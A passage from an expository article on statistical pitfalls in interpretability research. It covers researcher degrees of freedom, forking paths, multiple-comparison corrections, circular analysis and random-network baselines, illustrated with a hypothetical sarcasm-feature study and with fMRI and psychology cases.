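| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above that baseline | 23 | 26–27 |
| Share of the possible gain above that baseline | 57.5% | about 57% |

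The reversal depends partly on how one corrects for the baseline, as the last row shows. ResNet-50 had only 40 points to gain above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 had more than 46. Dividing each model's gain by the points available, a common way to correct for guessing, makes the two practically equal. Neither correction preserves the published order. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had put little weight on that order, since they found few significant differences among their nine models and concluded that none mattered in practice. More importantly, the raw scores looked like measurements of understanding but included up to 10 points that didn't reflect it.

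Elimination doesn't fully explain participants' scores, and they did learn something about the units. In one condition of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they could not rule out an answer by elimination. They still scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image, so photographs kept their lead. The occlusion experiment is also more reliable because it included a group without references as a baseline.

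### Confidence and accuracy

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks in which participants could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated an SAE feature, heatmaps of where it fired in each, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After quality checks, the researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six image models.

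The table lists the models by participants' reported confidence. A location score of 50 is chance. A higher agreement score means that different people described the same feature more similarly.

| Model | Confidence (1–5) | Location score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 3.68 | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| ViT-B | 3.61 | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | 3.51 | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| ViT-S | 3.43 | 80.3 | 0.493 |
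| DINOv3 | 3.41 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 3.38 | 71.4 | 0.443 |

People felt most confident about DINOv2, but it came last on location and agreement, and second to last on how well the descriptions matched the images. According to Colin and colleagues, other researchers had treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

DINOv2 is only one model out of six, and the confidence ratings span only 0.3 of a point. Among the other five, confidence and location score give the same ranking, except that CLIP and ViT-S are swapped. Confidence and accuracy also rose together in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. So a feeling of understanding does carry some information. But someone who chose a model by that feeling would have chosen DINOv2, and could not have told from the feeling alone that it was the exception.

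A clear theme in a unit's top-activating examples is fair evidence that those examples have something in common, but very weak evidence that the unit represents the theme, or that the theme will hold in another dataset or at weaker activations. A researcher who feels she understands a unit has a hypothesis about it, and the strength of that feeling shouldn't count as evidence when she tests it.

Researchers may also have less chance than these participants to find out when the feeling is wrong. Borowski and colleagues told participants after each trial which photograph was correct, so people who misunderstood a unit soon found out. A researcher who reads twenty top examples and writes down a label gets no feedback unless she tests the label. If she labeled the unit "sarcasm", she could take 20 new remarks, half of which activate it, and use the label to predict which ones do. A colleague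 who hasn't seen the label should make predictions too, because some remarks will be easy to guess without it, and she can measure what the label adds only by comparing their scores.

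## Researcher degrees of freedom

Even in a simple test of the "sarcasm" label, the researcher has to make decisions, such as how strong an activation must be to count as firing and whether to keep remarks that her colleagues disagree about. Simmons and colleagues introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such decisions. Their examples include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for.

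Often no option is clearly right. Simmons and colleagues reviewed about 30 articles from one psychology journal to see how researchers handled reaction times that seemed too fast or too slow. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. For slow responses, the cutoffs ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. A researcher could defend any of these, including whichever one makes her result significant.

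### Four choices and a 61% error rate

Simmons and colleagues ran 15,000 simulations for each type of flexibility to measure its effect on the false-positive rate. In each simulation, they drew data for two groups of 20 imaginary participants from the same distribution, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They then analyzed the data in several ways and recorded whether at least one analysis gave p < 0.05. A single fixed analysis would give a false positive 5% of the time.

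| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group and, if p is too high, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Ignore gender, control for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
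| Choose the measure and add people | 14.4% |
| Choose the measure, add people and choose how to treat gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher who can combine all these options has 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses to choose from. These analyses overlap heavily because they reuse the same data, so the 61% error rate is the same as about 18 independent tests would produce. With a stricter cut-off of p < 0.01, the error rate for all four freedoms combined is still 21.5%.

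Adding data looks like the most innocent item in the table. In one survey, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data. The simulated researcher in the table tested the data only twice. Another simulated researcher started with 10 people per group, tested after adding each further person per group, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

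Simmons and colleagues also produced an absurd finding with real participants. They reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Everything they reported was true, but they left out that they had tested 34 students and used a third song, analyzed the data after roughly every 10 participants, and asked 11 other questions. One was the father's age, which they used as a control variable. Without it, p was 0.33.

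The 61% is the false-positive rate when there is no effect and a researcher uses all four freedoms. The simulation doesn't measure how often real researchers do so. According to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), many later articles still cited the work to suggest that a high share of published findings in psychology are false.

### Forking paths

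The simulated researcher ran several analyses and kept whichever one worked. Gelman and Loken use the term "forking paths" for cases where the researcher may run only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. This affects the p-value, which describes how often chance would produce such a result if someone repeated the whole study many times. Each repetition would give different data, so the p-value depends on which analyses she would have run on data she never saw.

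Suppose the sarcasm researcher fixes her direction, layer and position in advance and runs a single test, in which the direction sorts 15 of 20 examples correctly. She reports p = 0.021. But if it had sorted 5 of the 20 correctly, she would have noticed that it separated the two groups just as well with the sign reversed, and reported a "sincerity direction". A direction unrelated to sarcasm would score 5 or fewer as often as 15 or more, so she would have a result to report 4.1% of the time. Her p-value should therefore be 0.041, even though she ran only one test.

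Her habit of rereading prompts after a near miss raises her false-positive rate further. If she would always find one ambiguous prompt to drop after a score of 14 or its mirror image, 6, the rate rises to 11.5%.

Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem in which 100 students tried to sense where a picture would appear on a screen. They did significantly better than chance with erotic pictures, but not with others. Bem told his critics that he had predicted the result for erotic pictures before collecting the data. Gelman and Loken have no reason to doubt him, but point out that his theory would also have explained students doing significantly worse than chance with erotic pictures, or men and women responding to different kinds. The claim that a model "represents sarcasm" is similarly loose, because it could be true at any layer and in many forms.

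They also describe a study of men's arm size and political attitudes. The predicted effect was not significant in the American sample on the scale the researchers had used in Denmark. The researchers removed two questions that had proved unreliable with Americans, and the effect became significant. Removing unreliable questions is sensible, but the researchers would have had less reason to look for them if the full scale had shown a significant effect.

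P-hacking, in its strict sense, means deliberately trying analyses until one gives a p-value below the cut-off, then reporting that one. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* distinguishes p-hacking from forking paths by intention, and notes that both can have the same effect on the results. A p-hacker could list the analyses she tried, but a researcher on a forking path never ran the alternatives and may not know what they were.

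The damage this does depends on the study. Gelman and Loken say it would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. If the sarcasm direction sorted 98 of 100 new prompts correctly, no plausible amount of rereading could explain that result.

### Counting the choices in the sarcasm study

Interpretability researchers make many choices of this kind. Suppose the sarcasm researcher repeats her study with SAEs. She looks for a sarcasm feature, steers the model with it and measures how many more of its replies are sarcastic.

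| Choice | Her options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Any of the 12 | 12 |
| Token position | Last word of the remark, full stop, last token of the prompt | 3 |
| Dictionary size | 768, 1,536, 3,072 or 6,144 entries | 4 |
| Sparsity | About 20, 40 or 80 active entries per token | 3 |
| Steering strength | Five values of α | 5 |
| Metric | Share of replies that a language model calls sarcastic, or share that a trained classifier does | 2 |
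| Site within the layer | After the attention step, after the feed-forward step, or the running total that both add to | Fixed |
| Feature-selection score | Correlation with sarcasm, or effect on the output | Fixed |
| Threshold | How strong an activation counts as firing | Fixed |
| Exclusion of prompts | Keep all, or drop the ambiguous ones | Fixed |

Multiplying the options in the first six rows gives 12 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 4,320 analyses. If she also had two options in each of the last four rows, there would be 69,120.

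If steering had no effect on sarcasm and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, on average 216 of the 4,320 analyses would be significant, and she needs only one for her figure. The chance of at least one false positive is hard to calculate because neighboring layers and similar strengths tend to give similar results, so the analyses are far from independent. Corrections for running many tests can help if she can list the tests. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections as a general remedy because it is unclear which choices, and how many, contributed to a finding.

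She could run all 4,320 analyses with a script, but she is more likely to try a dozen, moving towards whatever looks promising. Her notebook would then list 12 analyses, even though she used the data to choose them from a much larger set. Keeping the setting with the funniest replies can mislead her in the same way, even if she never calculates a p-value.

### Evidence that the choices matter

These options would be harmless if they all led to the same answer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this for dictionary size. They compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They matched features across SAEs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 features (43%) had no close match in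 the SAE with 768. Lin and Liu (2026), who argue in *Position* for stating the assumptions behind causal claims, give this share as about a third.

The share depends on what counts as a close match, which is another choice the analyst makes. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after exploratory analysis. They had some grounds for the GPT-2 threshold. When they inserted features from the larger SAE into the smaller one, those below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction of the activations, while those above 0.7 tended to worsen it by duplicating information it already captured.

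One of the unmatched features fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3, so a researcher who looked only at that SAE might have concluded that the model has no such feature. Using a larger SAE doesn't completely solve the problem, because larger SAEs also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues broke down an "Einstein" feature from a 49,152-entry SAE into parts that included science, fame and Germany. Similarly, a sarcasm feature in one SAE might be part of a "sarcasm about work" feature in another.

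Leask and colleagues call the choice of SAE dictionary size subjective and advise trying several to see which suits the task. This is good advice for someone building a sarcasm detector, who can check whether the detector works. But a researcher claiming that the model has a sarcasm feature could keep trying sizes until such a feature appears, so she should report every size she tried. The paper's evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't cover very large SAEs.

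The method of choosing a feature matters too. Researchers often rank SAE features by how closely their activations track a behavior, then steer with or ablate the top-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A ranking method selected 39 features for the task. Ablating the top one barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

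Guo and colleagues say they picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Their broader test covered four model–SAE pairs. They predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer, considering only ablations that had some effect. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a probe. The probe did worse than guessing, but it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires elsewhere.

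Correlation is a reasonable guide to what text a feature responds to, and a gradient is a better guide to the effect of editing the feature. A researcher who doesn't specify which of these she wants to measure can rank features both ways and report whichever top feature looks more impressive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, cites work in which minor experimental choices changed the circuits researchers found.

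### Seventy teams, one dataset

Varying one choice at a time shows that a choice can matter, but not how much results vary when researchers make all their usual choices. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured this variation in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with its normal methods and give a yes or no answer for each. Each hypothesis predicted activity in a particular brain region. All but one team had published fMRI research before.

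No two teams analyzed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where 50% would be an even split. For every hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result, so a researcher who wanted one could have gotten it with a method that a laboratory already uses.

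The 20% disagreement reflects mistakes as well as defensible choices. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that were roughly the reverse of most others, and four of these teams had failed to separate the brain's response to potential gains from its general activity during the task.

The yes-or-no format of the answers exaggerated the disagreement, as *The Failure of Blobology*, a reply to the study, argues. Many teams had very similar maps before they applied a cut-off, and combining the maps revealed consistent activity that individual teams had often missed. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same cut-off method and the same definitions of brain regions to every team's map, the answers still varied about as much.

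They also asked researchers to bet on the results in two markets, one for team members and one for outsiders. On average, the team members, who had analyzed the data themselves, predicted that 60% of teams would report a positive result, and the outsiders predicted 69%. The true average was about 28%.

Personal bias doesn't seem necessary for researchers to get different results from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, a quarter of the results from 71 teams were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior views explained the variation. Researchers can also largely agree. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 research groups analyzed recordings that track brain activity with light, and at least 80% of them agreed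 on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like this in interpretability. Lan and colleagues describe the closest case, an accidental one in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because of their methods. Lan and colleagues chose this case because the studies conflicted, so we can't use it to estimate how often interpretability researchers would disagree.

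A many-team study of a neural network would be easier to run in some ways. Activations have no scanner noise, and the organizers could train a network with a known mechanism and so know which teams were right. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that natural networks may not always have one right answer. They often contain several pathways that each suffice to produce the same behavior, so two teams could report incompatible circuits that fit the network equally well. Their disagreement would then come from both the teams' choices and the existence of more than one right answer.

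### Reporting every path

If several analyses are defensible, a researcher can run them all and report the range of results. This is called multiverse analysis, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend it for complex datasets, preferably with more than one team. A specification curve displays the results by plotting the estimated effect from every analysis, from smallest to largest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one.

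The sarcasm researcher first has to separate the choices that are part of her claim from those that shouldn't matter. If she claims that the model represents sarcasm at layer 8 and at the full stop, a failure at layer 2 doesn't count against the claim. But the claim shouldn't depend on which of the 4 dictionary sizes, 3 sparsity levels, 5 steering strengths and 2 metrics she uses, and these combine to give 120 analyses. She also has to choose the layer and position without using the prompts she will test on.

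Suppose steering increases the share of sarcastic replies in 96 of the 120 analyses, with a median increase of 4 percentage points (these results are invented). The other 24 all use the highest strength, at which the model writes nonsense. Her original figure would have shown only the best analysis, an increase of 15 points, but the curve shows a modest effect that holds under most reasonable choices. She could also steer with randomly chosen features in the same 120 ways. If their curve looks much like hers, the effect isn't specific to the sarcasm feature.

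One weakness of a multiverse is that it treats all its paths as equally good. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses brain maps from 55 of the 70 teams, states this assumption: "all pipelines are assumed to be correct". A mistaken model like the four teams' would count as much as a sound one. In the sarcasm study, including the highest strength lowers the median, and the researcher could defend leaving it out because the replies at that strength are nonsense. But deciding what to include is another researcher degree of freedom, and a biased researcher could fill the curve with options she knows are favorable. Researchers should list their options and the reasons for including them, so that readers can remove those they disagree with.

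Computation is another limit. The full set of 4,320 analyses requires 144 SAEs, one for each combination of layer, dictionary size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens, so training 144 the same way would take about 43 billion. Testing every steering setting on 100 prompts would take 216,000 replies. Her narrower claim would take only 12 SAEs and 6,000 replies, and she could reduce the computation further by using SAEs that others have trained or by running a random sample of the paths. For a much larger model, even 12 SAEs may be too many to train, and she may have to vary only the two or three choices most likely to change the answer.

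A multiverse also covers only the choices that the researchers thought to vary. If every analysis uses the same classifier and language model to detect sarcasm, and both mislabel rudeness as sarcasm, all 120 results could agree and still be wrong.

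## Multiple comparisons and circular analysis

A multiverse analysis suits a researcher who can test one claim in many ways. But researchers often apply the same test to many candidates, such as 36 places to read a sarcasm direction or thousands of SAE features that might track sarcasm. With that many tests, some candidates are likely to pass by chance, which is the problem of multiple comparisons.

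### How many false positives to expect

Suppose that none of m candidates has any effect, and that each test has a false-positive rate of a. A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, all m of them avoid one with probability (1 − a)^m, so

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − a)^m

If none of 36 sites has a real effect and each is tested independently at a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%. The average number of false positives is the number of tests times the false-positive rate, here 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, whether or not the tests are independent.

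The sarcasm researcher's 36 tests are not independent, because neighboring layers have similar activations. If all 36 always gave the same result, the chance of a false positive would be only 5%, so the true chance lies between 5% and the figure for independent tests. Her test is also stricter than 5%, since a direction that performs at chance sorts 15 or more of 20 prompts correctly only 2.1% of the time. Even at that rate, testing 36 independent sites would produce at least one score of 15 or better 53% of the time.

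SAEs make the number of comparisons much larger. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the example of a dictionary with 32,000 features. Testing each one at the 5% level would produce 1,600 false positives on average if no feature tracked sarcasm. If 50 features did track it and the test caught them all, about 97% of the significant features would be false positives.

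### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, by dividing the significance cut-off by the number of tests. With m tests and a cut-off of 0.05/m for each, the chances of a false positive add up to at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. This limit holds however the tests depend on each other.

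For the 36 sites the cut-off becomes 0.0014, and the sarcasm researcher needs 17 of 20 correct instead of 15. A direction with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 17 only 11% of the time, compared with 42% for the uncorrected 15. For 32,000 features the cut-off is about 0.0000016, which on 20 prompts only a perfect score would pass. If she writes 100 prompts, she needs 66 correct for the 36 sites, and the same direction reaches that about 84% of the time.

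The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher declares significant. The researcher chooses a target rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and gives each rank i a cut-off of i × q/m. She then finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cut-off, and declares that result and every result ranked before it significant. The table shows the procedure applied to ten invented p-values with q = 0.05.

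| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Accepted? | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.005 | No | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | No | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | No | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | No | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | No | 0.035 | No |
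| 8 | 0.210 | 0.005 | No | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.005 | No | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.005 | No | 0.050 | No |

Without correction, seven results would be significant. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. The result at rank 3 misses its own cut-off, but Benjamini-Hochberg keeps it because the result at rank 5 meets its cut-off.

The procedure keeps false positives to at most 5% of discoveries on average across many studies, but anywhere from none to all of these five results could be false. The standard proof of this limit requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. If there are no real effects, every discovery is false, so the procedure must return an empty list at least 95% of the time, as Bonferroni does.

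Bonferroni suits a claim that a model represents sarcasm at a single site, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of candidate features for further experiments, where a few false positives are tolerable. Both corrections require m, the number of tests, to include every test the researcher ran. If she tried 36 sites but sets m to 12, the number of layers in her figure, she has corrected for only a third of her search.

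Correction also reduces statistical power, so a result that misses a strict cut-off may still be real. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) criticize brain images that hide every region below the cut-off, because readers then take those regions to have no effect. They recommend showing the weaker regions faintly and outlining the significant ones. The sarcasm researcher could likewise plot all 36 accuracies and mark those that remain significant after correction.

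### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of uncorrected testing is an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers usually test each one separately. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They first presented the scan on a conference poster in 2009.

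Bennett et al. scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs, and compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. At p < 0.001 without correction for multiple comparisons, and requiring at least three adjoining voxels, they found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no active voxels remained, even when they raised the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

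Testing all 130,000 voxels in a typical scan at a significance cut-off of 0.001 would give about 130 false positives. Many researchers relied on such a cut-off plus a minimum cluster size, but Bennett and colleagues object that the same values can't be right for both 15,000 and 45,000 voxels. In the five journals they checked for 2008, between 60% and 75% of the relevant fMRI articles had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had. Some researchers corrected certain comparisons but not others, depending on the result of each.

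One scan of one fish can't show how often the usual methods fail. It is persuasive because everybody knows the right answer in advance, which we rarely do when studying a living brain or a trained network.

### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Correcting for multiple comparisons addresses whether an effect exists. Circular analysis, which means choosing a result and measuring its size on the same data, is a separate problem that affects the estimate of that size.

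If all 36 of the researcher's directions are no better than chance, each accuracy is 50% plus noise. The typical size of that noise, called the standard error, is about 11 percentage points with 20 prompts. The largest of 36 independent noise values averages about 2.1 standard errors above zero. A site she had picked in advance would average 50%, but the best of the 36 would average about 73%, or 14.7 of 20, which is close to her actual best score of 15.

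Keeping only the results that pass a cut-off also exaggerates real effects, and a stricter correction can make this worse. For the direction whose true accuracy at sorting prompts is 70%, the passing scores average about 80% at the uncorrected cut-off and 87% at the Bonferroni cut-off.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) looked for this problem in research that links brain activity to personality. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. Using published estimates of that noise, Vul and colleagues reasoned that correlations above about 0.74 should hardly ever appear, yet many studies reported them. They asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated and got answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure,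 kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data.

Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and analyzed them in this way. The selected voxels correlated very strongly with a made-up personality score, and the scatterplots looked convincing. They also jokingly offered to sell a list of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. They had chosen the stocks from 3,315 candidates using ten days of data.

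In a subtler case from their sample, researchers studying jealousy reported that activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03). They had chosen the location for its correlation in men, which inflated only the men's figure. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake if she found the site where a sarcasm direction works best in one model, tested the same site in a second model, and concluded from the lower score that only the first model represents sarcasm.

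Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the criticism overstated, said that its main points were already familiar in the field, and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate results. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict cut-offs. The 87% average is an example, because the direction had to pass a strict cut-off on 20 prompts and its score would be inflated even if she had tested no other direction. Yarkoni's explanation is compatible with Vul et al.'s, and a larger sample reduces both kinds of inflation.

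Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called the practice "double dipping". According to a report by the journalist Begley, *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they examined the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in the previous year and found double dipping at least once in 57 (42%).

A researcher can double dip even when the comparison she reports is not the one she used for selection. A web page about the paper at the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, England, describes a simulation with four conditions, A to D. The analyst picks a brain region that is more active in A than in D, then compares A with B inside it. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the test gives p < 0.01. Selecting on A minus D favors voxels where noise raised A, and those voxels also look more active in A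 than in B. Similarly, a researcher biases her second comparison if she picks a site because it separates sarcastic from sincere remarks, then uses the same sarcastic remarks to show that it also separates sarcastic from hostile ones.

Splitting the data after looking at it can also produce a spurious effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall change in a group of neurons, divide them by baseline activity, and discover that the neurons with low baselines became more active. Some of those neurons were low only by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway. The same can happen in a steering experiment if a researcher looks only at the prompts that drew the least sarcastic replies before steering. The usual way to avoid circular analysis is to use one part of the data for selection and another to measure the effect.

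### A network that had learned nothing

A network with random weights can serve as the dead salmon in interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then computed each layer's principal components, the directions along which the averages varied most, and tested whether each component correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

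The researchers expect a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction to remove the individual correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it is not due to chance. Although the network has learned nothing about sentiment, its random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

A better comparison is therefore between the trained network and random ones. The researchers train the same kind of probe on many randomized copies of the network and calculate

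p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.01. In this test on a trained BERT with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a trend toward doing better. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

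In a third experiment, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's token embeddings, its activations before the first layer, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the researchers randomized the layers but kept the embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% at the last layer. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer the difference was clearly significant. The trained model therefore adds some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

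Brain researchers can make the same mistake when they test a new finding against chance instead of against what they already know. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that such circular reasoning, which presents existing knowledge as discovery, affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies in a decade.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The table applies them to the sarcasm study.

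| Error | What it would look like in the sarcasm study | Would correcting for many tests fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of 36 sites wins by luck, or a new random seed gives a different SAE feature | Only the lucky site |
| Misspecification | No single direction captures how the model represents sarcasm, so even the best one fits badly | No |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits explain the sarcastic replies equally well | No |
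| Mismatch between measure and claim | The direction detects sarcasm, and she claims that the model uses it | No |

The random BERT result has two problems. The uncorrected correlations contain estimation error, and the probe measures whether someone can read sentiment from the activations, not whether the network computes it. Random networks help expose the second problem.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

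Enkhbayar's paper tries to control the false discovery rate for SAE features using Model-X knockoffs. For each feature, the analyst constructs a fake partner that has the same statistical relationships with the other features, without looking at the labels. The fake therefore contains no information about the labels beyond what the real features already contain.

The analyst then trains one classifier to predict the labels from all the real and fake features together. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its partner's weight. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so the number of features with very negative scores is an estimate of how many useless features have very positive ones. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

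(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the features with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar applied the method to an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The SAE has 32,768 features, too many for the method, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, 129 of the 512 passed the threshold. This means at most 11 features lost to their fakes by the threshold margin or more.

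Choosing the 512 was not circular, because average activation doesn't depend on whether a review is positive. But the other 32,256 features went untested, including rare ones that might be the best sentiment detectors. The guarantee requires the analyst to know how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar assumes they follow a bell curve, which poorly describes SAE features that are zero most of the time, and estimates their relationships from the data. Enkhbayar doesn't measure how far this weakens the guarantee, and uses a single random seed, so a different set of fakes might have selected different features.

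Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its method supports. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated studies. The paper also describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, although the method limits only false discoveries, not the number of real features missed.

The paper also contains a circular measurement, because it uses the scores that determined which features were selected as evidence for the selection. Enkhbayar notes that the selected features' average score is 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, and says that a ratio of 2 or 3 is usually enough to be meaningful. But if every score were normally distributed random noise, selecting the top quarter would still give a ratio of about 2. The observed 5.4 is well above that baseline,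 so there is probably real signal, though less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results. Each look is another test, so this is a form of multiple comparisons. In Simmons and colleagues' simulation, it raised the false-positive rate to 22%. As data accumulate, the p-value for a direction with no real effect drifts up and down, and someone who keeps looking will eventually see it drop below 0.05. The temptation is strong in interpretability because new prompts are easy to add.

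One solution is to choose the number of looks at the data in advance and divide the 5% false-positive rate among them, for example by testing five times at a cut-off of 0.01. This is stricter than necessary because the looks reuse much of the same data, and clinical trials use less strict versions. But the method fails if the researcher decides to take a sixth look.

Anytime-valid tests allow any number of looks at the data. One such test works like a betting game. The sarcasm researcher starts with $1 and bets before each prompt that her direction will sort it correctly. Her money is multiplied by 1.4 if it does and by 0.6 if it doesn't. For a worthless direction, the two outcomes are equally likely and the multipliers average 1, so the game is fair and she can't expect to gain by choosing when to quit. By a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance of her money ever reaching $20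 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every prompt, stop as soon as she has $20, and still have a false-positive rate of no more than 5%.

This freedom to choose when to stop reduces power somewhat. Fifteen correct answers out of 20 would leave her with about $12, short of the $20 she needs, although 15 is significant under the ordinary test. With 16 correct she would have about $28. If her direction has a true accuracy of 70%, she will need around 40 prompts on average to reach $20. The game corrects only for her choice of when to stop. If she plays it at all 36 sites and reports the best, she needs $720 at that site, as with a Bonferroni correction.

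### When the effect is real but means something else

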